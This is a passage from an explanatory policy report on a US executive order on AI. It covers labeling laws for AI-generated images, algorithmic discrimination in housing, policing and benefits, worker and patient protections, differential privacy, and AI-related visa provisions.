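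Critics also question what labels should describe, because "AI-generated" indicates how a picture was made but not whether it misleads. A broadcaster may have good reason to use AI to disguise a witness's face, and a genuine photograph with a false caption can deceive people. A label such as "manipulated" addresses the harm more directly, but someone has to judge what counts as misleading.

Labels are more useful for helping honest publishers prove their work is genuine than for catching liars, because a news agency has good reason to preserve its signatures and a propagandist will choose a tool that leaves no mark. An unmarked picture would become suspicious only if nearly all honest publishers marked theirs. The benefits therefore depend on wide adoption, which the order could not bring about through voluntary guidance alone.

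### Laws that require marking

California and the European Union have since made marking compulsory. Their rules took effect together at the start of August 2026, after California state senator Josh Becker worked on them with European lawmakers, according to Maxwell (2026) in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* that the two sets of standards are meant to give users a history of when and how someone used AI to make or change content.

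California's original 2024 law applied to providers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. These providers had to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool for detecting it. The law left out text, the hardest kind of content to mark reliably. Compliance began poorly. In mid-August, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing.

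California has widened the law twice. A 2025 amendment added duties for large online platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. These duties address the loss of records between the camera and the viewer, which marking by AI companies cannot prevent. On September 30, 2026, the state enacted SB 1000, which removed the million-user threshold and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Small companies that offer image generators to Californians may now have to mark their output too.

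## What did the order do about discrimination and about workers?

Landlords, employers, police forces and benefit offices use AI to help decide whom to accept, hire, investigate or pay, and it can lead them to treat some groups unfairly. Section 7 of the order dealt with this discrimination, and section 6 dealt with AI's effects on jobs and working conditions. Neither section created new legal rights. Biden told agencies to enforce existing laws and to explain how those laws applied to AI.

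### How a screening program can discriminate

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for people of a particular race, sex or other legally protected group. It can occur in tenant screening, for example, where a landlord sends an applicant's details to a company whose software matches them with credit files, eviction cases and criminal records. The company returns a report, often with a score or a recommendation. Hundreds of companies sell these reports, earning about a billion dollars a year in total, according to guidance that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD 2024) issued under the order. Some programs only gather records, while others use data on past tenants to identify facts associated with eviction and count those facts against new applicants.

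The Fair Housing Act forbids intentional discrimination in housing, even when it is carried out with software. A landlord discriminates intentionally by using race, or a proxy for it such as ZIP code, as a criterion. Excusing a bad record for White applicants but not for similar Black applicants is also intentional discrimination.

The Act also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Suppose a landlord accepts only applicants with credit scores above 700. According to figures that HUD cites, more than half of White households have such scores, compared with 21 percent of Black households. If the applicants resembled the national population, the rule would exclude a larger share of Black applicants than White applicants.

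That gap does not by itself make the rule illegal. HUD's guidance sets out a three-step test:

1. The person challenging the rule must prove that it causes, or predictably will cause, a disparate impact, or that it reinforces segregation.
2. The landlord or screening company must then prove that the rule is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose, such as finding tenants who will pay the rent.
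3. If it succeeds, the challenger can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

A challenger can attack a credit-score rule at the second step because credit scores estimate the risk that a person will default on a loan, not that a tenant will fail to pay rent. HUD knew of no study showing that credit scores predict a successful tenancy. Many households in financial difficulty pay their rent first and fall behind on other debts, which lowers their scores even though putting rent first suggests they are reliable tenants. At the third step, a challenger could propose ignoring the score when a government voucher pays much of the rent.

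Deleting race from the data may not prevent either kind of discrimination, because a model can give more weight to other facts that correlate with race and reach the same result. Bad data can add to the problem. For example, software that matches court records by name alone is more likely to mix up people whose surnames are common among Hispanic, Asian or Black Americans.

Disparate impact matters especially for AI because a model has no motive for a court to discover. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that rent-screening algorithms can reduce the housing available to poor communities of color without any discriminatory intent. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, a landlord who bought such a system in good faith would usually face little legal risk.

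### Coordinating the enforcement of existing law

Section 7.1 directed the attorney general to help agencies enforce existing civil rights law in matters involving AI. The head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices. The division also held four quarterly exchanges with federal, state and local agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). Officials quoted in Biometric Update's *US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement, civil rights* (2024) promised a "whole-of-government approach" and warned banks, landlords and employers that they would be held accountable for unfair results.

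Coordination made sense because different agencies oversee housing, lending and employment, and the same kind of scoring model can affect decisions in all three. But coordination gave investigators no new power to inspect a company's model. It also did little for people who never learned that an algorithm had helped reject them and so had no reason to complain.

Section 7.2(a) of the order told agencies to prevent discrimination by AI in federal programs and benefits, but exempted their civil and criminal enforcement powers. An agency therefore had to consider whether an algorithm wrongly denied people benefits, but arguably not whether an algorithm unfairly chose people to investigate for fraud.

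### Police, courts and prisons

The order commissioned a study of AI in criminal justice. The attorney general sent the president a short version on October 29, 2024, and the Justice Department published the full report on December 3. The report found that most AI in the field was still conventional statistics, and it recommended conditions for using AI there.

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of photographs and returns possible matches. The Justice Department advised police to treat a match only as a lead, and not to identify or arrest anyone without other evidence. A trained examiner, ideally from outside the case team, should review all the top results. Police could hide the software's similarity scores so that a high score does not sway the examiner. The department also wanted minimum standards for image quality and extra safeguards for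 searches that use sketches, which produce more false matches. Police should log their searches and should not search for people solely because they attended a protest.

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Its main danger is a feedback loop. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, they record more offenses there, and a model trained on those records will predict more crime there, which sends police back. The report suggested leaving out data from patrols that the model had prompted. It also recommended testing a model on data from before its introduction, because patrols may prevent some of the crimes it predicts and make a good forecast look wrong. Police should measure complaints, use of force and public trust as well as crime rates. They should also consider whether social services would work better than a patrol.

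Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges may use them when deciding bail or sentences. A score can be equally reliable for two groups by one measure and unfair by another. In the following example, each group has 100 people. In both groups, the tool identifies 80 percent of the people police later rearrest, and 80 percent of its high-risk labels are correct.

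| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People whom police later arrest again | 50 | 20 |
| People among them whom the tool labels high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| People wrongly labeled high-risk | 10 of the other 50 | 4 of the other 80 |
| False alarm rate | 20 percent | 5 percent |

A person in group A who will not be arrested again is four times as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk. Researchers have proved that an imperfect tool cannot equalize all these measures when the groups' arrest rates differ. The Justice Department called such trade-offs inherent in risk assessment. Arrest figures may also reflect biased policing, so the department suggested that developers consider using charges or convictions instead.

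It also recommended testing each tool on the local population and comparing its results with human judgment. Minnesota's prison authorities, for example, found that their own tool outperformed a national one. Defendants should be told that a court is using a score and, where feasible, be able to correct errors in the data behind it.

These recommendations did not bind the state and local authorities that run most American policing and courts. The department's reliance on good local policies was unlikely to satisfy critics who distrusted the agencies. In *Overview of EPIC's Comments to DOJ and DHS*, Villegas Bravo (2024) accused the Justice and Homeland Security departments of a long pattern of misusing surveillance tools. She was commenting on a related review of police technology, part of which the Justice Department later completed in this report.

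### Public benefits

States and localities run many programs that the federal government funds, and some use algorithms to help decide who qualifies. A mistake in such a system can deprive thousands of people of food or medical care before anyone notices. Section 7.2(b) gave the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture 180 days to write documents on the use of such algorithms in programs they administer, including Medicaid and food assistance, and specified what the documents should cover. The White House announced in April 2024 that both departments had done so.

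| Subject | Health and Human Services plan | Agriculture guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Telling recipients that an automated system is in use | When a state or local government must tell the Secretary that it relies on one |
| Human review | Appeals to human reviewers, and room for expert staff to use their judgment | When people can appeal to a human reviewer or get help from a person |
| Finding mistakes | Regular checks for unjust denials | Audits and, if necessary, correction of the logic behind a decision |
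| Fairness | Analysis of whether results are equitable and just | Analysis of whether outcomes are equitable |

These safeguards depend on one another. A family that does not know why it lost its food assistance cannot easily challenge the decision, and an appeal to a human reviewer achieves little if the reviewer cannot see how the system reached its answer. The order's instructions to the Agriculture Department were stronger on making decisions reviewable, because they called for systems that let auditors examine individual decisions. Its instructions to the Health Department covered notifying the recipients themselves, which made them stronger on notice.

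### Housing, credit and hiring

HUD released two guidance documents on May 2, 2024. One, on tenant screening, held landlords responsible for their decisions even if a screening company did the work. The company could also be liable, and a disclaimer in its contract would generally not protect it. Two federal courts had accepted that screening companies could be liable in some circumstances, although one later ruled that the plaintiff had not proved that the company made housing unavailable.

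HUD recommended that landlords publish their criteria and ignore irrelevant records, such as eviction cases that the tenant won. A rejection letter should give the exact reason, including the required score and the applicant's score. Applicants should be able to dispute a record as irrelevant as well as inaccurate. HUD also advised screening companies to test their models for discriminatory effects and to prefer models that people can interpret, especially where this reduces accuracy only slightly. Consumer and housing advocates welcomed the advice as "desperately needed", according to NCLC's *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*.

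The other document covered targeted advertising. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024) explains that HUD wanted advertisers and online platforms to know that the Act applied to them too. An advertiser can discriminate by choosing an audience that leaves out a protected group. A platform's software can produce a similar result even if nobody chooses to exclude that group. For example, if young single people click on an apartment advertisement more often, the software may stop showing it to families with children.

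For lending, Biden could only encourage two independent regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to require the companies they regulate to check loan-approval models and automated property valuations for bias. He also encouraged the Access Board, a federal body concerned with disability, to study AI that analyzes eye movements, gait or gestures and might treat disabled people unequally.

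The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, and published it in April 2024, about six months early. The department told contractors that they keep their own legal duties when they buy a hiring tool from a vendor. HUD gave landlords similar advice.

### Jobs, working conditions and pay

Section 6 first required two reports to the president within 180 days. One, from the Council of Economic Advisers, had to examine AI's effects on the labor market. In July 2024, the council published an analysis of which occupations were most exposed to AI. AI that takes over part of a job may make the worker more productive or let the employer hire fewer people, so exposure does not always lead to job loss.

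The Labor Department had to report on how well the government could help workers who lose their jobs to AI "and other technological advancements". The wider wording was sensible because a dismissed worker can rarely prove that AI was the cause. The department had to consider unemployment insurance and job-training programs and identify possible new laws. Section 6 did not itself create or fund any new help.

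The order also asked the department for principles and specific steps that employers could follow. These had to cover:

- the risk of losing jobs, changes in the skills jobs require, and the evaluation of applicants and workers
- pay, health and safety, fair treatment, and legally protected activity such as organizing a union
- the data employers collect about workers, and how openly they do so

The Labor Department published eight principles in May 2024 and more detailed guidance that October. It asked employers to give workers and their representatives a genuine say in how they choose, use and oversee AI. It also called for human oversight, openness about AI systems and limits on collecting workers' data. The principles and guidance were voluntary, so an employer that adopted AI without consulting workers faced no penalty under them.

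The department's guidance on pay had more force because it explained an existing law, the Fair Labor Standards Act. Section 6(b)(iii) required the department to make clear that employers using AI to monitor or assist workers must still pay them for all the hours the law counts as work. For example, a program that tracks keystrokes might record six and a half active hours in an eight-hour shift. The worker may have spent the rest reading documents or waiting for the next call, which can also count as work. At $20 an hour, paying only for the recorded time would cost that worker $30 a day.

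### The dispute over disparate impact

Civil rights advocates had reason to find this approach weak, since the order relied on encouraging independent regulators and advising landlords, police and employers. Conservatives objected that it went too far, and in their 2024 platform Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Both complaints had some basis, because section 7 added few duties but pressed agencies to look for unequal outcomes as well as deliberate bias.

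Trump attacked disparate impact directly in Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025. He told agencies to eliminate liability for it as far as possible and declared that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes", according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). Agencies have since made several changes:

- The Justice Department removed disparate impact in December 2025 from its rules for recipients of federal money. In August 2026, HUD (2026) proposed changes to its own version of those rules, citing the Justice Department's action.
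- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its rules on equal access to credit, according to Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*.
- The Federal Housing Finance Agency repealed its fair lending rule, although the companies it regulates must still obey the Fair Housing Act, according to Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*.

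In January 2026, HUD also proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave the subject to the courts. It argued that the rules presumed discrimination wherever groups had different outcomes. This overstates the effect of the three-step test, because a challenger must first prove that a particular policy caused the difference, and a landlord can still justify the policy.

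The opponents' concern about cost is stronger. A landlord with ten apartments cannot test a vendor's model and may not know in advance which criteria a court would accept. The National Apartment Association's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates* records that the landlords' group had urged HUD to rescind guidance based on disparate impact. Fear of lawsuits could also push companies toward informal quotas. The Supreme Court recognized that danger in 2015, when it upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required proof that the challenged policy caused the disparity.

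### What remains of the guidance

HUD withdrew its advertising guidance effective September 17, 2025, and announced the withdrawal the following April in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). The department complained that agencies sometimes used nonbinding guidance to impose burdens without proper accountability. It now keeps such documents only if they are necessary and make compliance easier.

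The tenant-screening guidance is not on that list of eight documents, or on a list of 13 more that *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) reproduced in July. But HUD has withdrawn two older documents on criminal records that the guidance cites. If HUD also deletes its disparate-impact rules, the three-step test will lose its basis in HUD's regulations.

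The guidance for federal contractors lost much of its legal basis on January 21, 2025, when Trump issued Executive Order 14173, revoking Executive Order 11246. That 1965 order had given the Labor Department power to police job discrimination by contractors. The Civil Rights Act still forbids such discrimination by most employers.

Even a final HUD rule could not abolish disparate-impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows them. HUD did not call such claims invalid in its January proposal, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). In a letter published by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), civil rights groups denied that Executive Order 14281 authorized the repeal and rejected HUD's explanation that it was merely deferring to the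 courts.

States can also act, and on September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, NFHA reported. Tenants can still sue under the Fair Housing Act within two years of the alleged discrimination. But to show that a screening model has a disparate impact, they need evidence of how it treats many applicants, and screening companies rarely disclose how their software works.

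## How did the order protect consumers, patients, students and personal data?

In sections 8 and 9, as in section 7, Biden relied mostly on existing law and told agencies to work out how it applied to AI. Section 8 covers people who use services that depend on AI, and more than half of it deals with health care. Section 9 covers personal data, mainly data that the government holds or buys.

### Consumer law and cloned voices

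Section 8(a) of the order encouraged independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. It also suggested that they clarify what companies must do when they use AI from a supplier. A bank that rents a loan-scoring model, for example, might have to investigate the supplier, monitor the model and be able to explain how it uses the model.

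Section 8(e) encouraged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, to combat unwanted robocalls that use AI. The FCC opened an inquiry into such calls on November 15, 2023, about two weeks after Biden signed the order. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, robocalls imitating Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

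On February 8, the FCC's commissioners ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Robocalls with AI voices are still legal but face the same restrictions as other calls with artificial or prerecorded voices, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although the FCC (2024) announced that the ruling made AI voices in robocalls illegal. A telemarketer generally needs a person's prior written consent, even if a live agent is controlling the artificial voice, according to Inside Global Tech (2024).

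The FCC's ruling gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing people who use cloned voices in scams, although they still have to find the callers. The agency was interpreting a statute it already enforced, so it could have acted without Biden's encouragement, and Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel the ruling.

### The health department's strategic plan

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 90 days to form an AI task force. The task force then had a year to write a strategic plan covering research, the safety of drugs and devices, health care and its financing, and public health. HHS published the plan on January 10, 2025, ten days before the order was revoked.

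The goals of HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025) are to encourage innovation, promote trustworthy AI, widen access to the technology and train workers to use it. The department wanted AI models to be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. It called a model valid if its estimates were accurate, and effective if it had shown benefits in real conditions. For example, a model might correctly predict which patients will get worse but help nobody because nurses receive too many alarms to act on them.

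The plan created no rights or obligations for the public, and the American Hospital Association (2025) noted that it had no immediate regulatory effect. The Trump administration published its own AI strategy for HHS on December 4, 2025. Crossan (2025), in *HHS Releases Strategy Positioning Artificial Intelligence as the Core of Health Innovation*, describes the strategy as following up on Trump's AI directives and bringing AI into the department's operations, research and public health programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025), federal policy has generally shifted from reducing risks to developing and adopting AI quickly. Biden's plan therefore probably has little influence on the department now.

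### Checking medical AI and regulating its use in drug development

Section 8(b)(ii) gave HHS 180 days to have its agencies develop a strategy for judging the quality of health care AI. The agencies had to identify what the government would need in order to assess tools before sale and monitor them afterward with real-world data. Both checks matter because a model trained on patients at a city hospital may do worse at a rural clinic, and its accuracy may fall as treatments change.

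The White House counted this strategy as finished in April 2024, but the strategy did not produce a national testing system. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive federal standards for AI in health care. Private organizations have filled part of the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance, and URAC, another accreditor, has a program for health care AI.

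HHS also had a year to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. The strategy had to set principles for every phase and identify where the government needed new rules, legal powers, money or staff. The risks differ greatly between phases. If AI suggests a useless molecule, laboratory tests will probably reveal the mistake, but a faulty AI analysis of a clinical trial could hide a dangerous side effect.

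The White House included the drug strategy in its one-year tally. The January 2025 plan also had a chapter on medical products, but HHS said the plan did not change or interpret drug law and was not formal guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more emphasis on speed. It recommended that the FDA help create "regulatory sandboxes" or centers where companies and researchers could quickly test AI tools if they shared their data and results.

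### A record of clinical errors

Section 8(b)(iv) required HHS to establish a program for identifying clinical errors caused by AI and to write specifications for a central record of the resulting harm. HHS had to work with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect and analyze confidential information about the safety of care. If the same software recommended a wrong dose at twenty hospitals, each hospital might blame the doctor who followed the recommendation, but a central record could show that the software had made the same mistake each time.

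The program was due by October 29, 2024. Two days later, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the part of HHS responsible for it, published a notice titled *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024), inviting the public to a November meeting to discuss how to implement the program and give "input on the future of the program". The program was still at an early stage, despite the White House's one-year tally.

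The error program's prospects have since worsened, and it is unlikely to be operating as Biden intended. In March 2025, HHS announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new office, and health care leaders questioned what would happen to AHRQ's safety work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHRQ merger raises questions about future of safety, quality work*. AJMC (2026) reported that in July 2026 researchers still did not know whether AHRQ would resume funding safety and quality research. HHS disputed the criticism of AHRQ's leadership and said the agency was strengthening its grants process.

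### Discrimination in patient care

The order gave HHS 180 days to consider how to help health care providers understand and obey civil rights law when they use AI. The department went further and issued a binding rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, published on May 6, 2024. HHS had proposed the rule in August 2022, more than a year before the order, so Biden's instruction was at most one reason for it. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, nevertheless presents the rule as a response to the order.

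The rule bars hospitals, insurers and other organizations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 1, 2025, these organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input could lead to discrimination, and to reduce that risk. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organization's size, so a large hospital with its own technology department must do more than a small practice.

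The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives the example of an equation that estimates kidney function. Older versions gave Black patients a higher score than other patients with the same test results. One common version multiplied the score by about 1.16, which would turn an 18 into a 21. Patients in the United States can generally start building up time on the kidney transplant list at a score of 20 or below, so the adjustment could make Black patients start later. A hospital can remove this risk by switching to a newer equation that does not use race.

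The office's other example is the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen and can give falsely high readings for patients of color. The office advised hospitals to train staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble. The rule is harder to apply here because an oximeter does not take race as an input. A case over oximeters would also resemble a disparate-impact claim, which HHS may be less willing to pursue since Trump's Executive Order 14281.

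The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support tools among them. In June 2026, HHS promised to keep enforcing the remaining protections. Of the five health care tasks, only this one led to a binding rule.

### Schools and transportation

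The Education Department had a year to develop guidance on AI, including a toolkit for school leaders. The toolkit had to cover human review of AI decisions, student privacy, and limits suited to schools. A principal could use it to ask whether a teacher can overrule an automated grade, or where a tutoring program sends pupils' data. The White House listed this task as complete in its one-year tally. Section 8(d) did not require schools to use the toolkit or set conditions for companies that sell AI to them, so its influence depended on whether local leaders chose to use it.

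In transportation, Biden asked mainly for advice and research. The Transportation Department had 30 days for the assessment that Stanford's researchers could not verify, and 90 days to seek advice from its committees on aviation, intelligent transportation and new technology. It had 180 days to direct its advanced research agency to explore the opportunities and challenges of AI, including in self-driving vehicles, and to consult the public. Officials also had to evaluate pilot projects to judge when they knew enough to regulate. The White House said the 90-day and 180-day tasks were complete, but none set a safety standard for vehicles.

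### Personal data that agencies buy

AI makes it easier to combine scattered records and infer things that people never disclosed. An agency with a phone's location data might work out where the phone's owner worships or receives medical treatment. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, can supply such data to the government.

Section 9 required OMB to evaluate what personal data agencies were buying and take steps to identify it in their inventories, including data they got through contractors. OMB also had to study how agencies handled the data, to inform possible new guidance. Purchases for national security were exempt. Neither task had a deadline, so the White House's tallies do not show whether OMB finished them. Section 9 did not forbid any purchase or require agencies to get a court's permission.

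OMB also had 180 days to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments. Federal agencies write these to explain what personal information a system collects, why they need it and how they will protect it. An assessment that describes each database separately may not show what AI could infer by combining them. The White House reported the request for comments complete in April 2024, but the order left any change to the assessments for later.

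### How differential privacy works

Part of section 9 concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less about individuals. The National Science Foundation had 120 days to fund a research network on them, and NIST had a year to write guidelines for evaluating one of them, differential privacy.

Removing names from a dataset often fails to protect the people in it. In 1997, the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching sex, ZIP code and birth date with public voter records. She found that these three facts could identify 87 percent of Americans (Near and Darais, 2023, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*).

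Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the published result. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is close to zero, every result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data.

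Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. The true number is 100 if Ana has it and 99 if she does not. Someone who knows every other patient's diagnosis could work out Ana's from the exact number, so the clinic adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, using a standard method called the Laplace mechanism. With ε = 1, a published figure of 100 or more is e, or about 2.7, times as likely if Ana has the disease as if she does not. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely could become at most 73 percent sure of her diagnosis (2.7 ÷ 3.7).

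| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities (e^ε) | Most a snooper could become sure, starting from 50 percent | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5 percent | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73 percent | 1 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995 percent | 0.1 |

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and in experiments the higher values have not always protected people meaningfully. Differential privacy also cannot stop inferences that do not depend on a person's own data. If a study shows that most smokers in a town have a cough, people may guess that a particular smoker has one even if she was not in the study.

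### What NIST tells agencies to check

A low ε is not enough, because other choices can weaken or destroy the protection. NIST's guidelines, numbered SP 800-226, advise agencies to check several things:

- Whether the guarantee covers a whole person or only one event. Protection for each taxi trip can hide a single journey but still reveal where a regular passenger lives.
- The total ε for all analyses of the same data. Ten analyses at 0.1 each add up to 1.
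- Whether the method allows a small chance of complete failure. Under one weaker definition, publishing one random person's full record could technically qualify as private.
- Whether the software comes from a well-tested library, since mistakes in custom code are easy to make.
- Who can see the original data. A breach that exposes them makes the guarantee worthless.
- Whether the agency has also published exact figures from the same data, which the noise does not protect.
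- How the noise affects small groups. An average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but can make a count of 12 useless.

NIST published the draft on December 11, 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order. It issued the final version on March 6, 2025, more than four months after the order's deadline and six weeks after the revocation. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) still credit Biden's order in the final version. NIST says the changes mainly made the wording more precise. The guidelines help an agency judge a vendor's promises but do not require the agency to use differential privacy.

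### Personal data in private hands

The main objection to section 9 is that it barely affected how companies use personal data. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law, so data brokers could keep selling the same records to private customers wherever existing laws allowed it. The administration answered that it had asked Congress for such a law. Biden called for bipartisan privacy legislation on the day he signed the order.

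This is a good answer about companies, but a weaker defense of the provisions on data brokers. Biden could have restricted what data his own agencies bought, at least where no statute required the purchase, but he only asked OMB to study the matter. Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law by the time Trump revoked the order.

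## How did the order support innovation, from visas to patents and competition?

Section 5 of the order was meant to make the United States a better place to develop AI. Biden wanted to attract foreign experts "not just to study, but to stay", give researchers more computing power, clarify patent and copyright rules, and keep a few large companies from controlling the market. His powers were limited in these areas because Congress sets the number of visas, writes intellectual property law and decides how much agencies can spend.

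### What the order could change about visas

The order's immigration provisions mainly concerned five visa categories.

| Category | Who it is for | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| O-1A | Temporary workers of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics | None |
| H-1B | Temporary workers in jobs that normally require a degree | 85,000, with exemptions for universities and some other employers |
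| J-1 | Exchange visitors, including many visiting researchers | None |
| EB-1 | Permanent residents of extraordinary ability, leading professors and researchers, and some executives | About 40,000 |
| EB-2 | Permanent residents with advanced degrees or exceptional ability | About 40,000 |

Biden could not raise these limits, and they matter most for permanent residence. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides most of these cases, approved 81,380 EB-2 petitions in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its *STEM-Related Petition Trends*. That is about twice the number of places, and the workers' spouses and children need places too. Approving EB-2 petitions faster therefore mostly makes the line longer. Indian and Chinese citizens wait longest because people from any one country can normally receive only 7 percent of the places.

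The executive branch controls much of the rest of the process. The order told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up applications and provide enough visa appointments for AI experts. Homeland Security also had to review its guidance on O-1A, EB-1 and EB-2 applicants, and on a program that admits the founders of start-ups. Three other provisions concerned less familiar rules:

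- **The J-1 skills list.** Some exchange visitors must go home for two years before they can get an H-1B visa or permanent residence. The rule applies to visitors whose skills their home country needs, according to a list that the State Department had last revised in 2009. The department had to consider updating it.
- **Renewal inside the country.** A worker whose visa has expired can often stay legally but needs a new visa to return after a trip abroad. That usually means visiting a consulate in another country and risking a long delay. The order asked the State Department to consider letting such workers renew from within the United States.
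- **Schedule A.** An employer sponsoring a worker for permanent residence usually has to show that no qualified American is available. Schedule A is a list of occupations, such as nursing, in which the Labor Department already accepts that there is a shortage. The department had 45 days to ask the public which AI and other technical jobs belonged on it.

The order could also help some applicants just by describing AI talent as important. An EB-2 applicant can ask for a national interest waiver, which removes the requirements for a job offer and a search for American candidates. Applicants must show that their proposed work has merit and national importance, that they are well placed to do it, and that the country would benefit from waiving these requirements. Law360's *How AI Executive Order Aims To Compete For Foreign Talent* argued that Biden's wording directly supported the first and last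 of these points.

### What the agencies did

The law firm Fragomen observed that the order mostly did not require agencies to change existing immigration policies, so the results would depend on the agencies' resources and initiative. At a January 2024 webinar, officials described plans to streamline applications and renewals, as McKenzie reported in *STEM Visa Expansion Efforts Detailed by Biden Officials* (2024). By May, however, new regulations had been slow to appear, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agency Response to AI Order Lags Despite Head Start* (2024).

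From January to April 2024, the State Department ran a trial that let certain H-1B workers renew their visas without leaving the United States. It offered 20,000 places to workers who had received their earlier visas in Canada or India, but did not make the trial permanent before Trump revoked the order. In December 2024, the department removed dozens of countries, including China and India, from the J-1 skills list. That was probably the most useful change for foreign researchers, because it let many of them stay without first spending two years at home.

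Homeland Security completed a revision of its H-1B rules that it had proposed a week before the order. The new rules took effect in January 2025 and dropped the requirement that employers submit an itinerary of work sites, according to Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Immigration 2025* (2025). They also made it easier for founders to get H-1B visas through their own companies.

The Labor Department published its questions about Schedule A in December 2023. It asked for data and reliable ways to identify shortages, and the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, built an index to identify them, according to Sumability's *Biden Issues Order to Attract AI Talent*. The department did not add any AI occupations to Schedule A.

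### Approvals before and after the order

Applications from highly skilled people had risen sharply before Biden signed the order. In January 2022, USCIS clarified how scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs could qualify for O-1A visas and national interest waivers. Requests for waivers rose from 14,610 in the 2021 fiscal year to 39,810 in 2023. O-1A petitions rose from 7,710 to 10,010, with almost all the increase in the first year. The 2023 fiscal year ended a month before the order, so the order did not cause either increase.

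The following table uses figures from the National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High-Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas* (2026).

| Fiscal year | EB-1 extraordinary ability: approvals | Denial rate | National interest waivers: approvals | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, before the order | 10,356 | 28.6 percent | 31,889 | 20.4 percent |
| 2024, mostly under the order | 12,231 | 27.8 percent | 27,526 | 29.0 percent |
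| 2025, mostly under Trump | 12,468 | 33.1 percent | 19,532 | 44.8 percent |

During the order's first year, approvals for extraordinary ability rose 18 percent but approvals of waivers fell 14 percent. These figures cover every field, not just AI, so they could obscure a small benefit for AI experts. They do not show the broad increase the order's supporters would have hoped for. Immigration lawyers thought the 2022 guidance had encouraged more marginal candidates to apply, which may partly explain the rising denial rate for waivers.

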